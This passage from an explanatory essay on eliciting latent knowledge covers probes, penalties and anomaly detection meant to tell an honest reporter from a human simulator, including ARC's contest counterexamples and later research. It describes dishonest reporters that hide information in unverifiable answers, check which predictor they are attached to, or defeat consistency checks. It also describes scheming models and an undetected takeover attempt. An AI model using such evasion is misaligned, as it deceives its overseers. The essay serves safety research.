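| Selectivity | 43 | 43 |
| Accuracy on the new scenes | 100% | 95% |
| Undetectable thefts reported | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
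| Match with a person's labels on the new scenes | 95% | 100% |

An accuracy of 95% would be respectable for a part-of-speech tagger, but here all the errors fall on the scenes the owner wanted a probe for. The owner also can't measure that 95%, because doing so takes someone who knows what happened. On the new scenes, the owner can measure only how often a probe matches a person's labels, and recalculating selectivity from those labels would put the belief probe ahead, 45 to 40.

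Other measures from linguistic probing, such as mutual information and description length, have the same problem. Truth and belief have the same value in every easy scene, so the data can't distinguish them. The mutual information between the labels and the representation is therefore the same whether the labels stand for truth or belief, and so is the labels' description length.

The control functions of Pimentel and colleagues look more promising because they degrade the representation and leave the labels alone. The owner could delete everything from the activations except the predicted video and the planned actions, then measure how much information about the labels is lost. But people can label every easy scene correctly from the video and actions, so the loss is zero even if the full activations also contain the diamond's exact location.

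### Why the most accurate probe is no safer

Perhaps the owner should train many probes and keep the most accurate one. A small model shows what this would select. Let $D$ be 1 if the diamond is there and −1 if it is gone, and let $B$ be the same for what a person would believe. Suppose the representation of a scene is

$$h = t\,D\,u + b\,B\,v + \epsilon$$

where $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular directions of length 1, $t$ and $b$ are the strengths with which the network encodes truth and belief, and $\epsilon$ is random noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction.

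In the easy scenes $D = B$, so the two signals always agree. If the diamond is present in half of the scenes, the most accurate linear probe adds the signals in proportion to their strengths, using the weights $w = t\,u + b\,v$. It answers "present" when $w \cdot h$ is positive. In an undetectable theft, $D$ is −1 and $B$ is 1, and the average score is

$$w \cdot h = b^2 - t^2$$

So the most accurate probe gets most undetectable thefts wrong whenever the network encodes belief more strongly than truth.

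If $t$ and $b$ are both 2.05, a probe that reads only one of the signals gets 98% of the easy scenes right. The combined probe gets 99.8%, because the noise in the two signals partly cancels. But it catches only half of the undetectable thefts, while the probe that reads only truth catches 98%. If $b$ rises to 3, the combined probe gets 99.99% of the easy scenes right and misses about 91% of the undetectable thefts. In both cases, choosing by accuracy on the easy scenes would favour the combined probe over the one that reads only truth. Systematic mistakes in the owner's labels would further favour probes that rely on belief.

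Real activations are much messier than this. But Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, observed a similar pattern in Llama, a family of open language models from Meta. They tested ways to get true answers from a model when nobody can label the task, including probes trained only on an easier task. Some of their datasets had two properties that a method might detect, and the prompt clearly specified one of them. Most methods detected whichever was more salient. On a set of political claims, these methods tended to detect a claim's political leaning rather than whether it was true.

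This failure is only indirect evidence about the SmartVault, because political leaning is not an observer's belief. Canavan and colleagues could see the failure because they had the right labels and had withheld them from the methods. They warn that when nobody has such labels, a failure like this could stay hidden until it did serious damage.

### Two kinds of human simulator

Whether the owner could keep out the belief probe by limiting probes more strictly depends on where the simulation of a person takes place. In an appendix, Christiano and colleagues distinguish a reporter that models people on its own from one that reuses the predictor's model of people. They concentrate on the first kind. This case needs fewer assumptions, since it can arise even if the predictor has no model of people, and preventing a reporter from reusing the predictor's model wouldn't prevent it from building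 its own. They don't connect the distinction with limits on probe capacity, so the connection drawn below is an inference from their argument.

A reporter that models people on its own has to contain a person's picture of the world and infer what that person would conclude from the video. A linear probe only computes a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can't compare the shadow on the pedestal with the position of the lamp unless the predictor has already done so. Limiting a probe's capacity therefore does hinder this kind of reporter.

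Selectivity is an imperfect guide to whether the limits on a probe are tight enough, though, because a control task measures the capacity to memorize arbitrary labels. Hewitt and Liang's smaller probes lost much of that capacity and still tagged real text almost as well as larger ones. Training on fewer sentences also made tagging probes more selective, which fits their reasoning that a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than a list of arbitrary facts. A person's reaction to a video mostly follows general rules, so a probe could be very bad at memorizing arbitrary labels and still have enough capacity to compute roughly what a person would believe.

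A reporter that reuses the predictor's model of people needs almost no capacity. If some direction in the activations already tracks "a person would think the diamond is there", a linear probe only has to find the weights for that direction. Any capacity limit loose enough to allow a useful linear probe will therefore also allow this reporter.

How common such a direction is depends on what the predictor has to predict. If the camera films only a pedestal, modeling its owner may help the predictor little. If the camera also films a guard, predicting when the guard will raise the alarm requires some model of what the guard believes. Language models learn mostly from human writing, and modeling people's beliefs helps predict much of it. Christiano and colleagues consider reuse almost inevitable if developers train the predictor and the reporter together.

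Strict limits can even favour the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues mention a predictor in which the diamond is in the room when two particular nodes have equal values. Suppose each node is either 0 or 1. A linear probe gives them the score $f(x,y) = \alpha x + \beta y + \gamma$, and whatever its weights are,

$$f(0,0) + f(1,1) = f(0,1) + f(1,0)$$

To detect equality, the probe would need positive scores on the left and negative scores on the right, which is impossible. So no linear probe can be the direct translator for this predictor, but a linear probe can still read a belief direction if there is one. A probe with a hidden layer could test for equality, but it would probably also be better at memorizing random labels, and so less selective. An owner who insisted on high selectivity might reject the direct translator and keep the probe that reports human belief.

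### A neuron for human belief

The owner could also try to find the right part of the predictor by studying how it works, which researchers call mechanistic interpretability. Even if a single neuron tracks the diamond, people might mistakenly pick one that tracks human belief about the diamond. Christiano and colleagues reply that people might recognize the belief neuron by its relations to other neurons. They don't say which relations, though some are easy to think of.

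Suppose a researcher wants to tell which of two neurons tracks the diamond and which tracks what a person would believe about it. The researcher has also found a neuron that tracks whether a screen is blocking the camera. In a scene where the theft is in full view, the researcher changes the screen neuron so that the predictor treats the theft as hidden behind a perfect screen. The diamond neuron should stay the same, because the diamond is gone either way. The belief neuron should change, because a person would no longer see the theft. This test doesn't require labels for any undetectable thefts.

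The researcher needs to start from the right screen neuron. The predictor might also have a neuron for "a person would think there is a screen", and others for what a person would think about thieves and locks. Most of these beliefs would be correct, so they would fit together in much the same way as the facts do. A researcher who started from the wrong screen neuron could therefore identify a whole set of belief neurons whose relations all looked sensible.

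The connections between facts and beliefs are more informative. Moving the diamond in view of the camera changes what people believe, but changing their beliefs doesn't move the diamond. Whether the guard calls the police depends directly on what the guard believes and only indirectly on the diamond. If the predictor keeps facts and beliefs in separate neurons and its computation follows these causal relations, researchers would have a good chance of telling facts from beliefs. The reply is therefore strong for simple cases.

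The reply is weaker when the diamond's presence is a very complicated function of the activations, which at worst takes more information to specify than the predictor itself. A reporter could "make up" the structure that researchers are looking for, as Christiano and colleagues put it, by working out how a person would interpret the predicted video and creating its own variables for the thief, the screen and the diamond, with plausible relations between them.

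Limiting the probe's capacity would help here, because a linear probe can't build all this, but it can't express a complicated honest translation either. Researchers using a larger probe would need a way to tell whether it had found a concept in the predictor or built one itself. Christiano and colleagues expect this to involve checking interpretations of different parts of the network against one another, and rules for preferring some structures over others. They add that a full definition of those checks and rules would be a plausible solution to ELK.

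### How many features behave like truth?

Collin Burns, a machine learning researcher, argued in 2022 that it might take very little extra information to pick out a model's own beliefs. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A language model will consistently represent only a few features that behave like truth. It may often be useful to represent whether a statement is true and whether people would think so, but rarely whether one particular celebrity would.
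2. Researchers can find these features without labels by looking for ones that obey logic. If a feature marks a statement as true, for instance, it should mark the negation as false.
3. One of the features they find will be the model's own belief.
4. Choosing among eight candidates takes only three bits of information, and choosing among 1,024 takes only ten. Researchers could get those bits without labels. On questions that no human can answer, a feature for human opinion should stay near 50%, while the model's own belief should be confident.

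The test in step 4 wouldn't distinguish the candidates in the two-probe example, even though the example seems to suit this argument because it has only two. Burns's test can separate knowledge from ignorance, but tampering is designed to make people confidently wrong. In the earlier example of a theft behind a perfect screen, the person was about 99.9% confident that the diamond was safe. Both features would therefore encode high confidence, but in conflicting answers.

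The owner might not need to know which candidate is honest. As a practical measure, Christiano and colleagues suggest training a variety of reporters and treating a plan as a problem if any of them reports tampering. They reason that a reporter that fails on hard cases will most likely fail by repeating what a human would say, so a report of tampering deserves attention even if only one reporter gives it. In the two-probe example, rejecting every plan that either probe flags would catch all 50 thefts.

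If any single objection is enough to reject a plan, more good plans are lost as the number of candidates grows. Suppose each candidate wrongly objects to 2% of good plans, independently of the others. With two candidates, 96% of good plans survive. With ten, 82% do, and with 1,024, about one in a billion. In practice, false alarms would overlap, so fewer good plans would be lost, but step 1 of Burns's argument still clearly matters. Canavan and colleagues tested combinations of probes and found that they sometimes helped, but not reliably. One combination avoided detecting political leaning on the political claims but failed in a similar test with online comments. These combinations used weighted sums of the probes' scores, so they didn't test the rule that any single objection is enough.

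Step 2 may also miss the feature the owner wants. Burns suggested that after finding one feature, researchers might look for another that is uncorrelated with it. On the easy scenes, truth and belief are perfectly correlated, so a search that had already found belief would pass over truth. Adding the 1,000 harder scenes without labels doesn't help much, because the correlation is still 0.90 if the other 950 are split evenly between safe diamonds and visible thefts. Christiano and colleagues also warn that their rule fails if developers make reporters diverse for the sake of diversity, and a search for uncorrelated features comes close to doing that.

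Requiring logical consistency also narrows the candidates less than one might hope. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) proves that quite arbitrary classifications can perfectly satisfy the consistency condition in Burns's method.

In a post about that paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues also dispute step 1. They expect a very capable model to simulate many other agents, some as knowledgeable as itself, and to represent what those agents know in much the same way as what it knows. It might even represent a near copy of itself that is wrong only about the question at hand, because it is useful to reason about what would follow if one were wrong. That copy would be confident on questions that no human can answer, so it would pass Burns's test. A network can also store far more features than it has neurons by overlapping them, which leaves room for a very large number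 of simulated agents. And some features may appear only with particular prompts, so the model's own belief might not be among the candidates, contrary to step 3.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that they have conceptual reasons for this view but no solid evidence. To test it, they wrote a set of claims that implied a political stance associated with certain mistaken beliefs, and checked whether Burns's method would find those beliefs in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. It mostly found inconsistent and inaccurate predictors. They suggest several explanations, including a bug in their code and a model too weak to detect the pattern. Despite the failed test, most of them still put a 90 to 95% probability on the hypothesis that the method can find other people's beliefs.

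The number of truth-like features in a capable model is therefore still an open question. Farquhar and colleagues say they would become much more optimistic if someone showed, from the workings of a network, that it encodes its own knowledge differently from the knowledge of agents it simulates. They find such a difference moderately plausible, but they tried and failed to think of a way to search for it. If someone found one, the owner could use it to recognize the model's own belief whether there were two candidates or a thousand.

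## Penalties meant to favour the honest reporter

Two reporters that match every label can still differ in their length, their speed and the parts of the predictor they read. Christiano and colleagues tried to exploit these differences with *regularizers*, penalties that developers add to the reporter's loss in training:

$$\text{total loss} = \text{loss on the labels} + \lambda \times \text{penalty}$$

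$\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. With perfect labels, only the penalty separates the direct translator from the human simulator, so training should favour whichever has the smaller penalty. Developers therefore want a penalty that is smaller for the translator for any predictor. Christiano and colleagues examined five candidates and described a counterexample to each, though some are much weaker than others.

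### Complexity

A human simulator has to contain a person's entire picture of the world, a procedure for drawing inferences from it, and a way to find the video in the predictor's state. A direct translator needs only a rule for recognizing each human concept in the predictor's variables. It doesn't have to encode the fact that thieves want diamonds, because the predictor's computation already includes it. A penalty on complexity therefore looks likely to favour the translator. Developers can apply one by penalizing large weights, for example, or by stopping training early. Restricting a probe to a linear function is a crude way to limit complexity too.

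The simulator's length depends on how complicated the person's model is, while the translator's length also depends on the predictor. Let $S$ be the length of the shortest simulator and $T(n)$ the length of the shortest translator for a predictor of size $n$. The penalty favours the translator only while $T(n) < S$. As $n$ grows, $S$ stays the same, but $T(n)$ may exceed it. Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor that reasons in ever finer physical terms, from solid objects to molecules, atoms and fields. At each stage the rule for counting the people in a room could get longer, although what people mean by "a person" hasn't changed.

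Training a reporter on fewer questions can change which reporter is simpler to describe. Suppose, for illustration, that the simulator takes 1,000 kilobits to describe and the translator must define 200 human concepts. A developer can shorten the translator's description by training a separate reporter for the one question about the diamond, which might involve only five concepts. This doesn't make the simulator's description much shorter, because the simulator still needs the person's whole model to answer well.

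| Length in kilobits | Small predictor | Medium predictor | Large predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule for one concept | 1 | 20 | 400 |
| Translator for all questions | 200 | 4,000 | 80,000 |
| Translator for the diamond question | 5 | 100 | 2,000 |
| Human simulator | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Narrowing the question makes the penalty favour the translator when the predictor is medium-sized. When the predictor is large, the penalty still favours the human simulator, which is half as long as the translator.

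The Game of Life shows how this could happen even when the translation is exact. People who see only cell counts might know an object by its size, its speed and how often it appears. If the object has a million cells instead of five, their description gets only a little longer, but the translator has to store the whole pattern cell by cell.

Nobody knows how large a real predictor would have to be before the order reversed. Christiano and colleagues admit that the physical example can't continue forever, because the physical world has finite complexity. They also suggest, as a caricature, that a method that works on tidy predictors with up to a billion parameters might work on messy real ones with up to a trillion, since most of a messy network's parameters wouldn't belong to a single model of the world.

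Description-length probing measures much the same quantity for a different purpose. Voita and Titov treated a short code as the finding because it showed that a probe could easily extract the tags from the vectors. Suppose the vault's owner has 10 million yes-or-no labels about the diamond, which would take 10,000 kilobits to send uncompressed. With the large predictor, anyone who already has the activations could recover all the labels from a 1,000-kilobit human simulator. A linguist would rightly conclude from this tenfold saving that the activations encode the labels in a fairly easy-to-read form. But the owner needs to know which reporter produced the short code, which in this case was the dishonest human simulator.

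### Computation time

A simulator also seems slower than a translator. To answer even one question, it has to work out what a person would conclude from the video, while a translator might look the answer up. But a penalty on running time seems open to the same objection as a penalty on length, since a translator for a predictor with $10^{13}$ variables may have to do a little work on very many of them.

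But the simulator's running time isn't necessarily fixed. Some inferences are prohibitively hard, such as working out what an encrypted message says. The predictor has also done a lot of inference already, and the translator can reuse the results, whereas the simulator starts again from the video. The translator's advantage could grow as the predictor grows.

So the outcome depends on how hard the training questions are. A person has to be able to label them confidently, which suggests that most won't require very hard inference, and the translator probably couldn't decipher an encrypted message either. Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out a clever set of questions that the translator would answer with much less computation, and they found this counterexample far less discouraging than the one about complexity. They would also be happy with a partial success, because if the fastest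 reporter used direct translation as one of several methods, developers might be able to extract that part and discard the rest.

### Variables that the predictor computes late

The predictor computes the video last. A human simulator needs the video, but a translator can read variables that the predictor computed earlier. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggested letting the reporter choose which activations to read, then penalising it for all the computation that produced them. They compare this with attaching a reporter at every layer of a network and preferring those at earlier layers. The penalty would also have to include the reporter's own computation. Otherwise the reporter could read only the predictor's inputs and redo the rest of the work itself.

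Suppose the predictor works through an episode in 100 steps. At step 60 it computes that a thief takes the diamond from behind a screen, and at step 90 that the screen later tears. The translator can answer "gone" at step 60. The simulator cannot determine that a person will notice until step 90, so it receives a larger penalty.

The breaker responds with a thief who tampers with the camera first and takes the diamond only if nobody can detect it. By step 40, the predictor has determined that the camera will show a diamond whatever happens, but the diamond's fate is open until step 60. A reporter that stops as soon as it can tell either that the diamond will be safe or that a person will believe so would answer "safe" at step 40, before an honest reporter could answer. Training could produce this reporter if the shortcut ever saves time on the labelled episodes. For that to happen, people's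 beliefs only need to be predictable before the facts in some of those episodes, and to turn out to be correct.

### Reporters that work with many predictors

Christiano and colleagues proposed penalizing reporters that work with many different predictors. A translator is specific to one predictor, and its rule for recognizing the diamond would give gibberish with almost any other. A human simulator reads only the variables for the video and the actions, so it would keep giving plausible answers if everything else in the predictor changed.

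ARC doesn't compare this with the random-model baseline that Zhang and Bowman used, but both test whether a readout depends on this particular network. Zhang and Bowman trained a fresh probe on the untrained network, while ARC would keep the same reporter and change the predictor. ARC's test would be too easy for a linear probe to pass, because the probe's weights refer to one network's coordinates and it would fail on nearly any other network. A linear probe that relied on the predictor's own model of what people believe would therefore pass, and it would probably pass the random-model baseline too, since an untrained network hasn't learned to predict people.

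Nobody can count all the predictors that a reporter works with, so ARC's version estimates how hard it is to find another one. A second round of training searches for the simplest predictor that is consistent with the reporter. Let $P$ be the length of the real predictor, $A$ the length of this alternative and $R$ the length of the reporter. If both predictors fit the reporter equally well, the penalty is

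$$P - A + R$$

The penalty is the reporter's length plus the predictor's, minus the length of the shortest alternative predictor the reporter would work with. The subtraction rewards a reporter for revealing more about the predictor. Suppose the predictor takes 5,000 kilobits. A translator of 2,000 kilobits might rule out every alternative shorter than 1,800, which gives a penalty of 5,200. A simulator of 1,000 kilobits might work with an alternative of only 100, which gives 5,900. The translator now has the lower penalty, although it is twice as long.

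ARC's counterexample is a reporter that checks which predictor it has. If the predictor matches a stored description, the reporter behaves as a human simulator, and otherwise it answers nonsense. It therefore works with exactly one predictor, and it needs little extra computation because a few random spot checks are enough. But it has to store the description. With the figures above, its length would be 6,000 kilobits, its refund 5,000 and its penalty 6,000, so it would still lose to the translator.

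The reporter that checks its predictor has a lower penalty than the translator when the predictor is huge but simple to describe, like a simulation in which many atoms obey the same few laws. Suppose such a predictor takes only 500 kilobits to describe and the translator still takes 2,000. The refund can't exceed 500, so the translator's penalty is at least 2,000. The other reporter takes 1,500 kilobits, gets the full refund and has a penalty of 1,500.

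It isn't clear that a predictor like this could exist. Besides the laws of physics, a good predictor has to know which initial arrangements of atoms are likely, including those that make up people. It must therefore contain a lot of human psychology, and may be no simpler than a person's own model of the world. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this makes the penalty work, because a human simulator reveals as much about the human part of the predictor as a translator does, but they consider the question unsettled.

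### Inconsistency across episodes

A human simulator evaluates each episode separately. If two episodes are nearly identical except that a screen tears in one, the simulator will report a theft only in that one. People who compared the two answers might become suspicious, even if each looked reasonable alone.

Christiano and colleagues also describe a subtler clue. Suppose a thief will take the diamond unless the vault stops the theft. The vault's AI sometimes takes an action that looks innocent, such as repeatedly reading one location in memory, but helps to corrupt the camera. The predictor accounts for this and, given the action, assigns a 49% chance to tampering and a 1% chance to the vault protecting the diamond. A person who doesn't understand what the action does would assign 1% to each. The diamond will therefore look safe in about half of these episodes, while the person would have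 expected 2%.

The direct translator reports tampering in 49% of the episodes, a safe diamond in 1%, and both in about 0.5%, as expected if the two are independent. When a diamond looks safe, the human simulator treats tampering and a safe diamond as equally likely explanations, so it reports each in 25% of the episodes. Independent events with these frequencies would coincide in about 6% of the episodes, but the simulator reports both in only about 0.25%, because one explanation makes the other unnecessary. (Christiano and colleagues give 0.5%, but their assumptions imply half that.) A penalty on this unexplained negative correlation would favour the translator.

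A bad reporter could learn to pass such checks. It could start from the human simulator's answers, search for combinations of events that would look suspicious, and adjust its answers until they didn't. To adjust them in the right direction, it needs information about where people's expectations are wrong. A model only twice the size of the person's might reveal enough of these errors without many runs of the enormous predictor. If the predictor is a trillion times larger than the person's model, running this smaller model takes very little computation by comparison.

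Christiano and colleagues suspect that some way to cheat always exists, since otherwise the consistency checks would be enough to determine the truth, but they call their argument "very far from watertight". If developers compare episodes at random, the reporter can't know which of its other answers a person will see, and keeping false answers consistent across every possible comparison might take more work than being honest. Complexity theory has a similar result: an examiner can verify far more by questioning two provers who can't communicate than by questioning one.

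### The prize-winning proposals

Early in 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited other people to find something better in a contest. To win, a proposal had to survive all the counterexamples published so far. ARC gave 32 winners $5,000 to $20,000 each and 24 honourable mentions $1,000 each, but nobody received the top prize. ARC also described a new counterexample for each main family of winning proposals.

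About half of the winners wanted to reward reporters whose answers were useful to another AI, for instance in guessing the predictor's activations. They were partly responding to the reporter that uses the predictor's state as a random seed, which had already defeated proposals to reward varied answers. Such a reporter's answers might contain information about the activations, but in a form too scrambled for an AI with limited computing power to use. ARC replied that a reporter could choose a simpler code, in which it describes a possible world that fits the video and uses the details people can't check to pass information to the other AI. Developers could make this harder by restricting how the reporter phrases its answers and by checking the answers for consistency. But people also can't check whether anyone has tampered with the camera, so the reporter might use its answer to that question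 as part of the code.

Sam Marks proposed that the reporter's answers should change gradually. In a series of thefts where the thief puts up the screen twice as fast each time, the direct translator always answers that the diamond is gone. The human simulator gives the same answer until the screen goes up between two frames of the video, then abruptly changes it. Developers could penalize a reporter for changing its answer a lot when the predictor's state has changed only a little. But a small change in the state can represent a large change in the world. If the predictor stores its beliefs as sentences, inserting the word "not" barely changes the state, but an honest reporter's answer should still flip.

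Several winning proposals limited how much of the predictor the reporter could read. If the reporter can select what to read, it can still stop once it has enough information to predict what a person will believe. If it can read only fixed locations, it may be unable to answer at all, because a predictor might store the same kind of fact in different places in different episodes. Other proposals would first compress the predictor's state so that the reporter could answer questions from it but couldn't reconstruct the video. But an ideal compressor could discard everything that means nothing to people and store only a compact version of what they would conclude.

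Abram Demski suggested using the reporter to intervene on the predictor. Developers would find the smallest change to the predictor's state that makes the reporter answer that the diamond is gone, rerun the later part of the predictor's computation, and ask people whether the reporter's other answers still made sense. The counterexample is a reporter that checks one small part of the state for alterations. It treats an alteration there as a coded instruction, such as "assume the diamond is gone", and simulates a person answering on that assumption. Altering that part would be the smallest change available, and the reporter's answers would all be consistent. This strategy works because the reporter's answers determine which variables the developers change. It would fail if researchers had identified the diamond's variables in some other way.

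Other winning proposals would train a series of gradually more capable predictors and update the reporter for each one. An honest reporter for a simple predictor might need only small changes to stay honest as the predictors improve. ARC notes that many machine learning researchers are optimistic for a similar reason. ARC's counterexample is a predictor that at some point adds a fundamentally different way of modelling the world, as if it had tracked individual cells in the Game of Life and then began to track gliders. The reporter would need a new translation for that part, and simulating a person might be simpler than learning one.

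### Many reporters and any alarm

The counterexamples depend on different pessimistic assumptions about the predictor, so a developer who had to act today could reasonably use many penalties at once. Christiano and colleagues recommend this in practice, and they also recommend treating a plan as a problem if any reporter flags tampering. They would vary the penalties, the architectures and the people who provide the labels. Some reporters would learn from a small set of extremely careful labels, and others from episodes as hard as possible for a simulator. Some would learn from data never given to the predictor, so that it couldn't reliably predict what people were able to detect.

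Under the rule, a penalty no longer has to favour honesty for every predictor, because only one reporter has to detect each problem. A change that accidentally favours the human simulator also does little harm, as long as other reporters don't share it.

Some contest entrants made nearly the opposite proposal, to keep the reporters that agreed with the rest. ARC answered that this can help only if some of the reporters are already honest, and that if training favours human simulators, selecting for agreement will probably favour them too. Another proposal was to create variety by hiding a random part of the predictor from each reporter. But if a simulator needs far fewer activations than a translator, almost any visible part large enough for translation will also be large enough for simulation.

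Acting on every alarm doesn't help if all the reporters are human simulators. Christiano and colleagues thought their practical methods might well work for predictors that mainly infer what is going on. They expected the methods would almost certainly fail for large models that do their own learning or planning internally.

### From penalties to explanations

In 2021, the approach that most excited Christiano and colleagues was to reward a reporter for being consistent for the right reasons, though it was also one of the vaguest. A translator and a simulator can both give consistent answers. The translator's answers are consistent because they reflect the structure of the predictor, whereas the simulator searches for a consistent story. Developers who could trace these reasons could reward consistency that came from the right one. ARC had no definition of a reason, and much of its later research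 has been an attempt to find one.

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from late 2022, applies this idea to the predictor itself:

1. Collect episodes in which the diamond appears on camera because it really is there.
2. Find an explanation, in terms of the predictor's weights and these inputs, of why it predicts such a specific pattern of pixels.
3. When the predictor says that a diamond will appear in a new episode, test whether the same explanation applies.

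The explanation might be that the camera picks up light reflected from an arrangement of atoms that stays put. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the picture doesn't change, but the explanation no longer applies because the atoms have moved. It also fails if someone feeds the camera a false image. The owner doesn't have to translate "diamond" into the predictor's terms or understand how the theft worked.

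Unlike ordinary anomaly detection, which looks for unusual inputs, mechanistic anomaly detection looks for inputs that the model handles in an unusual way, even if they look normal. An alarm would not always mean theft, since a harmless new way of protecting the diamond might also give the picture a new cause. An owner who would rather reject a few good plans than lose the diamond could tolerate these false alarms.

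ARC suggested testing the method in small artificial worlds. One is a Game of Life grid with two sensors. In training, whenever live cells reach the two sensors exactly 200 steps apart, a single glider has travelled from one to the other. The method should flag an episode in which two separate gliders happen to arrive 200 steps apart. ARC expected an ordinary trained classifier to solve such tests easily, because nothing in them makes a human simulator easier to learn, but solving them by comparing explanations is difficult.

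This needs a mathematical account of explanation. ARC's attempt began with the paper *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, which Mark Xu discussed in an interview with Filan (2023). The paper tries to formalize the rough but reasonable estimates that mathematicians make before they have a proof. Its central idea is to treat quantities as unrelated until someone points out a reason they are related.

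A June 2026 post from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) gives an example from number theory. A function equals 1 if a number has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate its average over all numbers up to $2^{30}$, or roughly a billion. Suppose someone checks 1,000 of them and finds 520 even cases and 480 odd ones. A pollster would assume that the other numbers resemble the sample and estimate the average at 40/1,000, or 0.04. ARC would start at zero, because there is no known reason for either case to be more common, and add only what the checked numbers contribute, which gives $40/2^{30}$, or about 0.00000004. ARC would move the estimate further only if somebody gave an argument for why one case should be more common. It wants its estimates of how AI models behave to be just as cautious.

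### Where the work stands

According to *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, by a former ARC researcher, explanations are supposed to make it possible to detect anomalies of this kind and to estimate the probability of behaviour too rare to show up in random tests. Hilton (2025) described the second task in *Low probability estimation*. Hilton's example is a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Hilton's team tested methods for making such estimates on language models with one to four layers.

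Anomaly detection has made less progress. According to the ARC post from June 2026, nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, let alone provided serious evidence for it. The post's author can't say how the method would work, and describes it as "mostly on the back burner" while ARC tries to understand why models perform well at all.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) now defines success more narrowly. According to its *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained networks released in January 2026, explaining a model amounts to estimating its loss from its internal workings, without relying on samples of its behaviour. For networks with random weights, ARC has methods that estimate average outputs more efficiently than sampling when the layers are wide. ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* says that these methods break down as networks get deeper,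 and that good estimates are hard to design for trained networks, even tiny ones. The contest, which has at least $100,000 in prizes, began with random networks of eight hidden layers, each 256 units wide.

One worry in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* is that an explanation of a model's performance could omit scheming, since a model that is scheming against its developers may perform just as well in training as one that isn't. The method has to explain the scheming reliably without spending effort on everything else that makes no difference to performance. Someone who had returned to ARC replied on the same page that the organization had much clearer answers to most of the post's questions in 2026 than in 2025.

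In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) announced a return as ARC's executive director and described the plan as two bets. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which Christiano considers very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour, so that gradient descent could do both. Christiano thinks this is less likely than not, and gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time. If the plan fails, there is a significant chance that ARC will know within 6 to 12 months. ARC can't yet explain even the simplest networks to its own standard.

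Estimating well would still leave part of ELK unsolved. In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano imagines asking for the probability that something would look horribly wrong if people investigated an incident. The estimate should jump when an AI starts trying to take over, unless the AI does so in a way the investigation wouldn't uncover. Like a human simulator, such an estimate misses what people wouldn't find. To avoid this, developers would have to specify what they want in terms of the causes of their observations. Christiano thinks explanations would help with this, but says ARC hasn't spent much time on it recently because finding explanations at all is probably the main bottleneck.

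## From encoded information to knowledge

Every penalty on a reporter depends on the assumption that the predictor knows what happened to the diamond. Decoding the theft from the activations with a probe doesn't establish this. If the mutual-information argument is right, a network's vectors preserve nearly everything in the input, including facts that don't affect the output. NLP researchers therefore distinguish properties that a network merely encodes from those it *uses*. A network uses a property if changing the encoding of that property changes the network's output.

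### Properties that the task made useless

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks on a task where a chosen property could not help. The networks had to decide whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. From a standard collection of 392,702 training pairs, the researchers kept the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so a network gained nothing by tracking tense. For comparison, they trained the same kinds of network on as many pairs with mixed tenses.

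Ravichander and colleagues then probed each network for tense. On the simplest network, which adds up the vectors of a sentence's words, the probe was right 82.2% of the time when tense had been useless and 82.4% when it had been useful, compared with 50% for guessing. They repeated the test for whether the subject was singular and whether the object was. Across four networks and three properties, the two accuracies never differed by more than three percentage points. As in Conneau and colleagues' tests, the probe couldn't have succeeded just by memorizing words.

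Most of the information about tense came from the networks' initial word vectors, which another algorithm had learned from ordinary text. When the simplest network started from random vectors instead, accuracy fell from 83.7% to 60.1%. That is still better than guessing, and networks that started from random vectors also encoded tense about equally well whether or not it was useful for their task.

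In an artificial version, the network had to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. The researchers inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings. The "c" was noise, but a probe could detect it well above chance. Larger networks encoded it more clearly than smaller ones but were no better at the task. A predictor big enough to run the SmartVault would presumably have room for many such irrelevant facts.

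### Nudging an activation

Interventions on the activations give more direct evidence of use. In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) studied how an LSTM language model makes verbs agree with their subjects. In "An official estimate issued in 2003 suggests", the verb has to be singular to match "estimate". They trained probes to predict the verb's number from the LSTM's activations. In the upper layer, a probe averaged 90% accuracy on sentences where the LSTM gave the right verb form a higher probability than the wrong one, but only 62% on sentences where it gave the wrong form a higher probability.

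That pattern suggests that the LSTM relies on what the probe detects. To test this, Giulianelli and colleagues paused the LSTM just after the subject, shifted its activations slightly in the direction that reduced the probe's error, and let it continue. In the example, the LSTM had scored "suggest" slightly higher than "suggests", but after the shift it scored "suggests" clearly higher. Its scores for the words between the subject and the verb barely changed.

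Across the test set, accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on ordinary sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% on nonsense versions with the same grammar. The first gain amounts to only about three of the 41 ordinary sentences. The second, 18 of the 369 nonsense sentences, is more convincing. These gains matter because a small change defined entirely by the probe affected a verb several words later. They don't show that the LSTM is more accurate on its own, since the researchers supplied the right answer in both cases.

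### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed properties instead of correcting them. They worked with BERT, which learns by filling in hidden words. Their procedure was:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from BERT's vectors.
2. Remove the part of each vector that the probe relies on.
3. Train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until no linear probe does noticeably better than guessing the most common label.
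4. Pass the stripped vectors to BERT's final step, and count how many words it still predicts correctly.

If the probe relies on a single direction $w$, step 2 replaces a vector $h$ with

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot w}\, w$$

Then $w \cdot h' = 0$, so the probe's score no longer depends on the input. Since any damage to the vectors might lower BERT's performance, Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions. They count a property as used only if removing it lowers performance more than removing random directions does.

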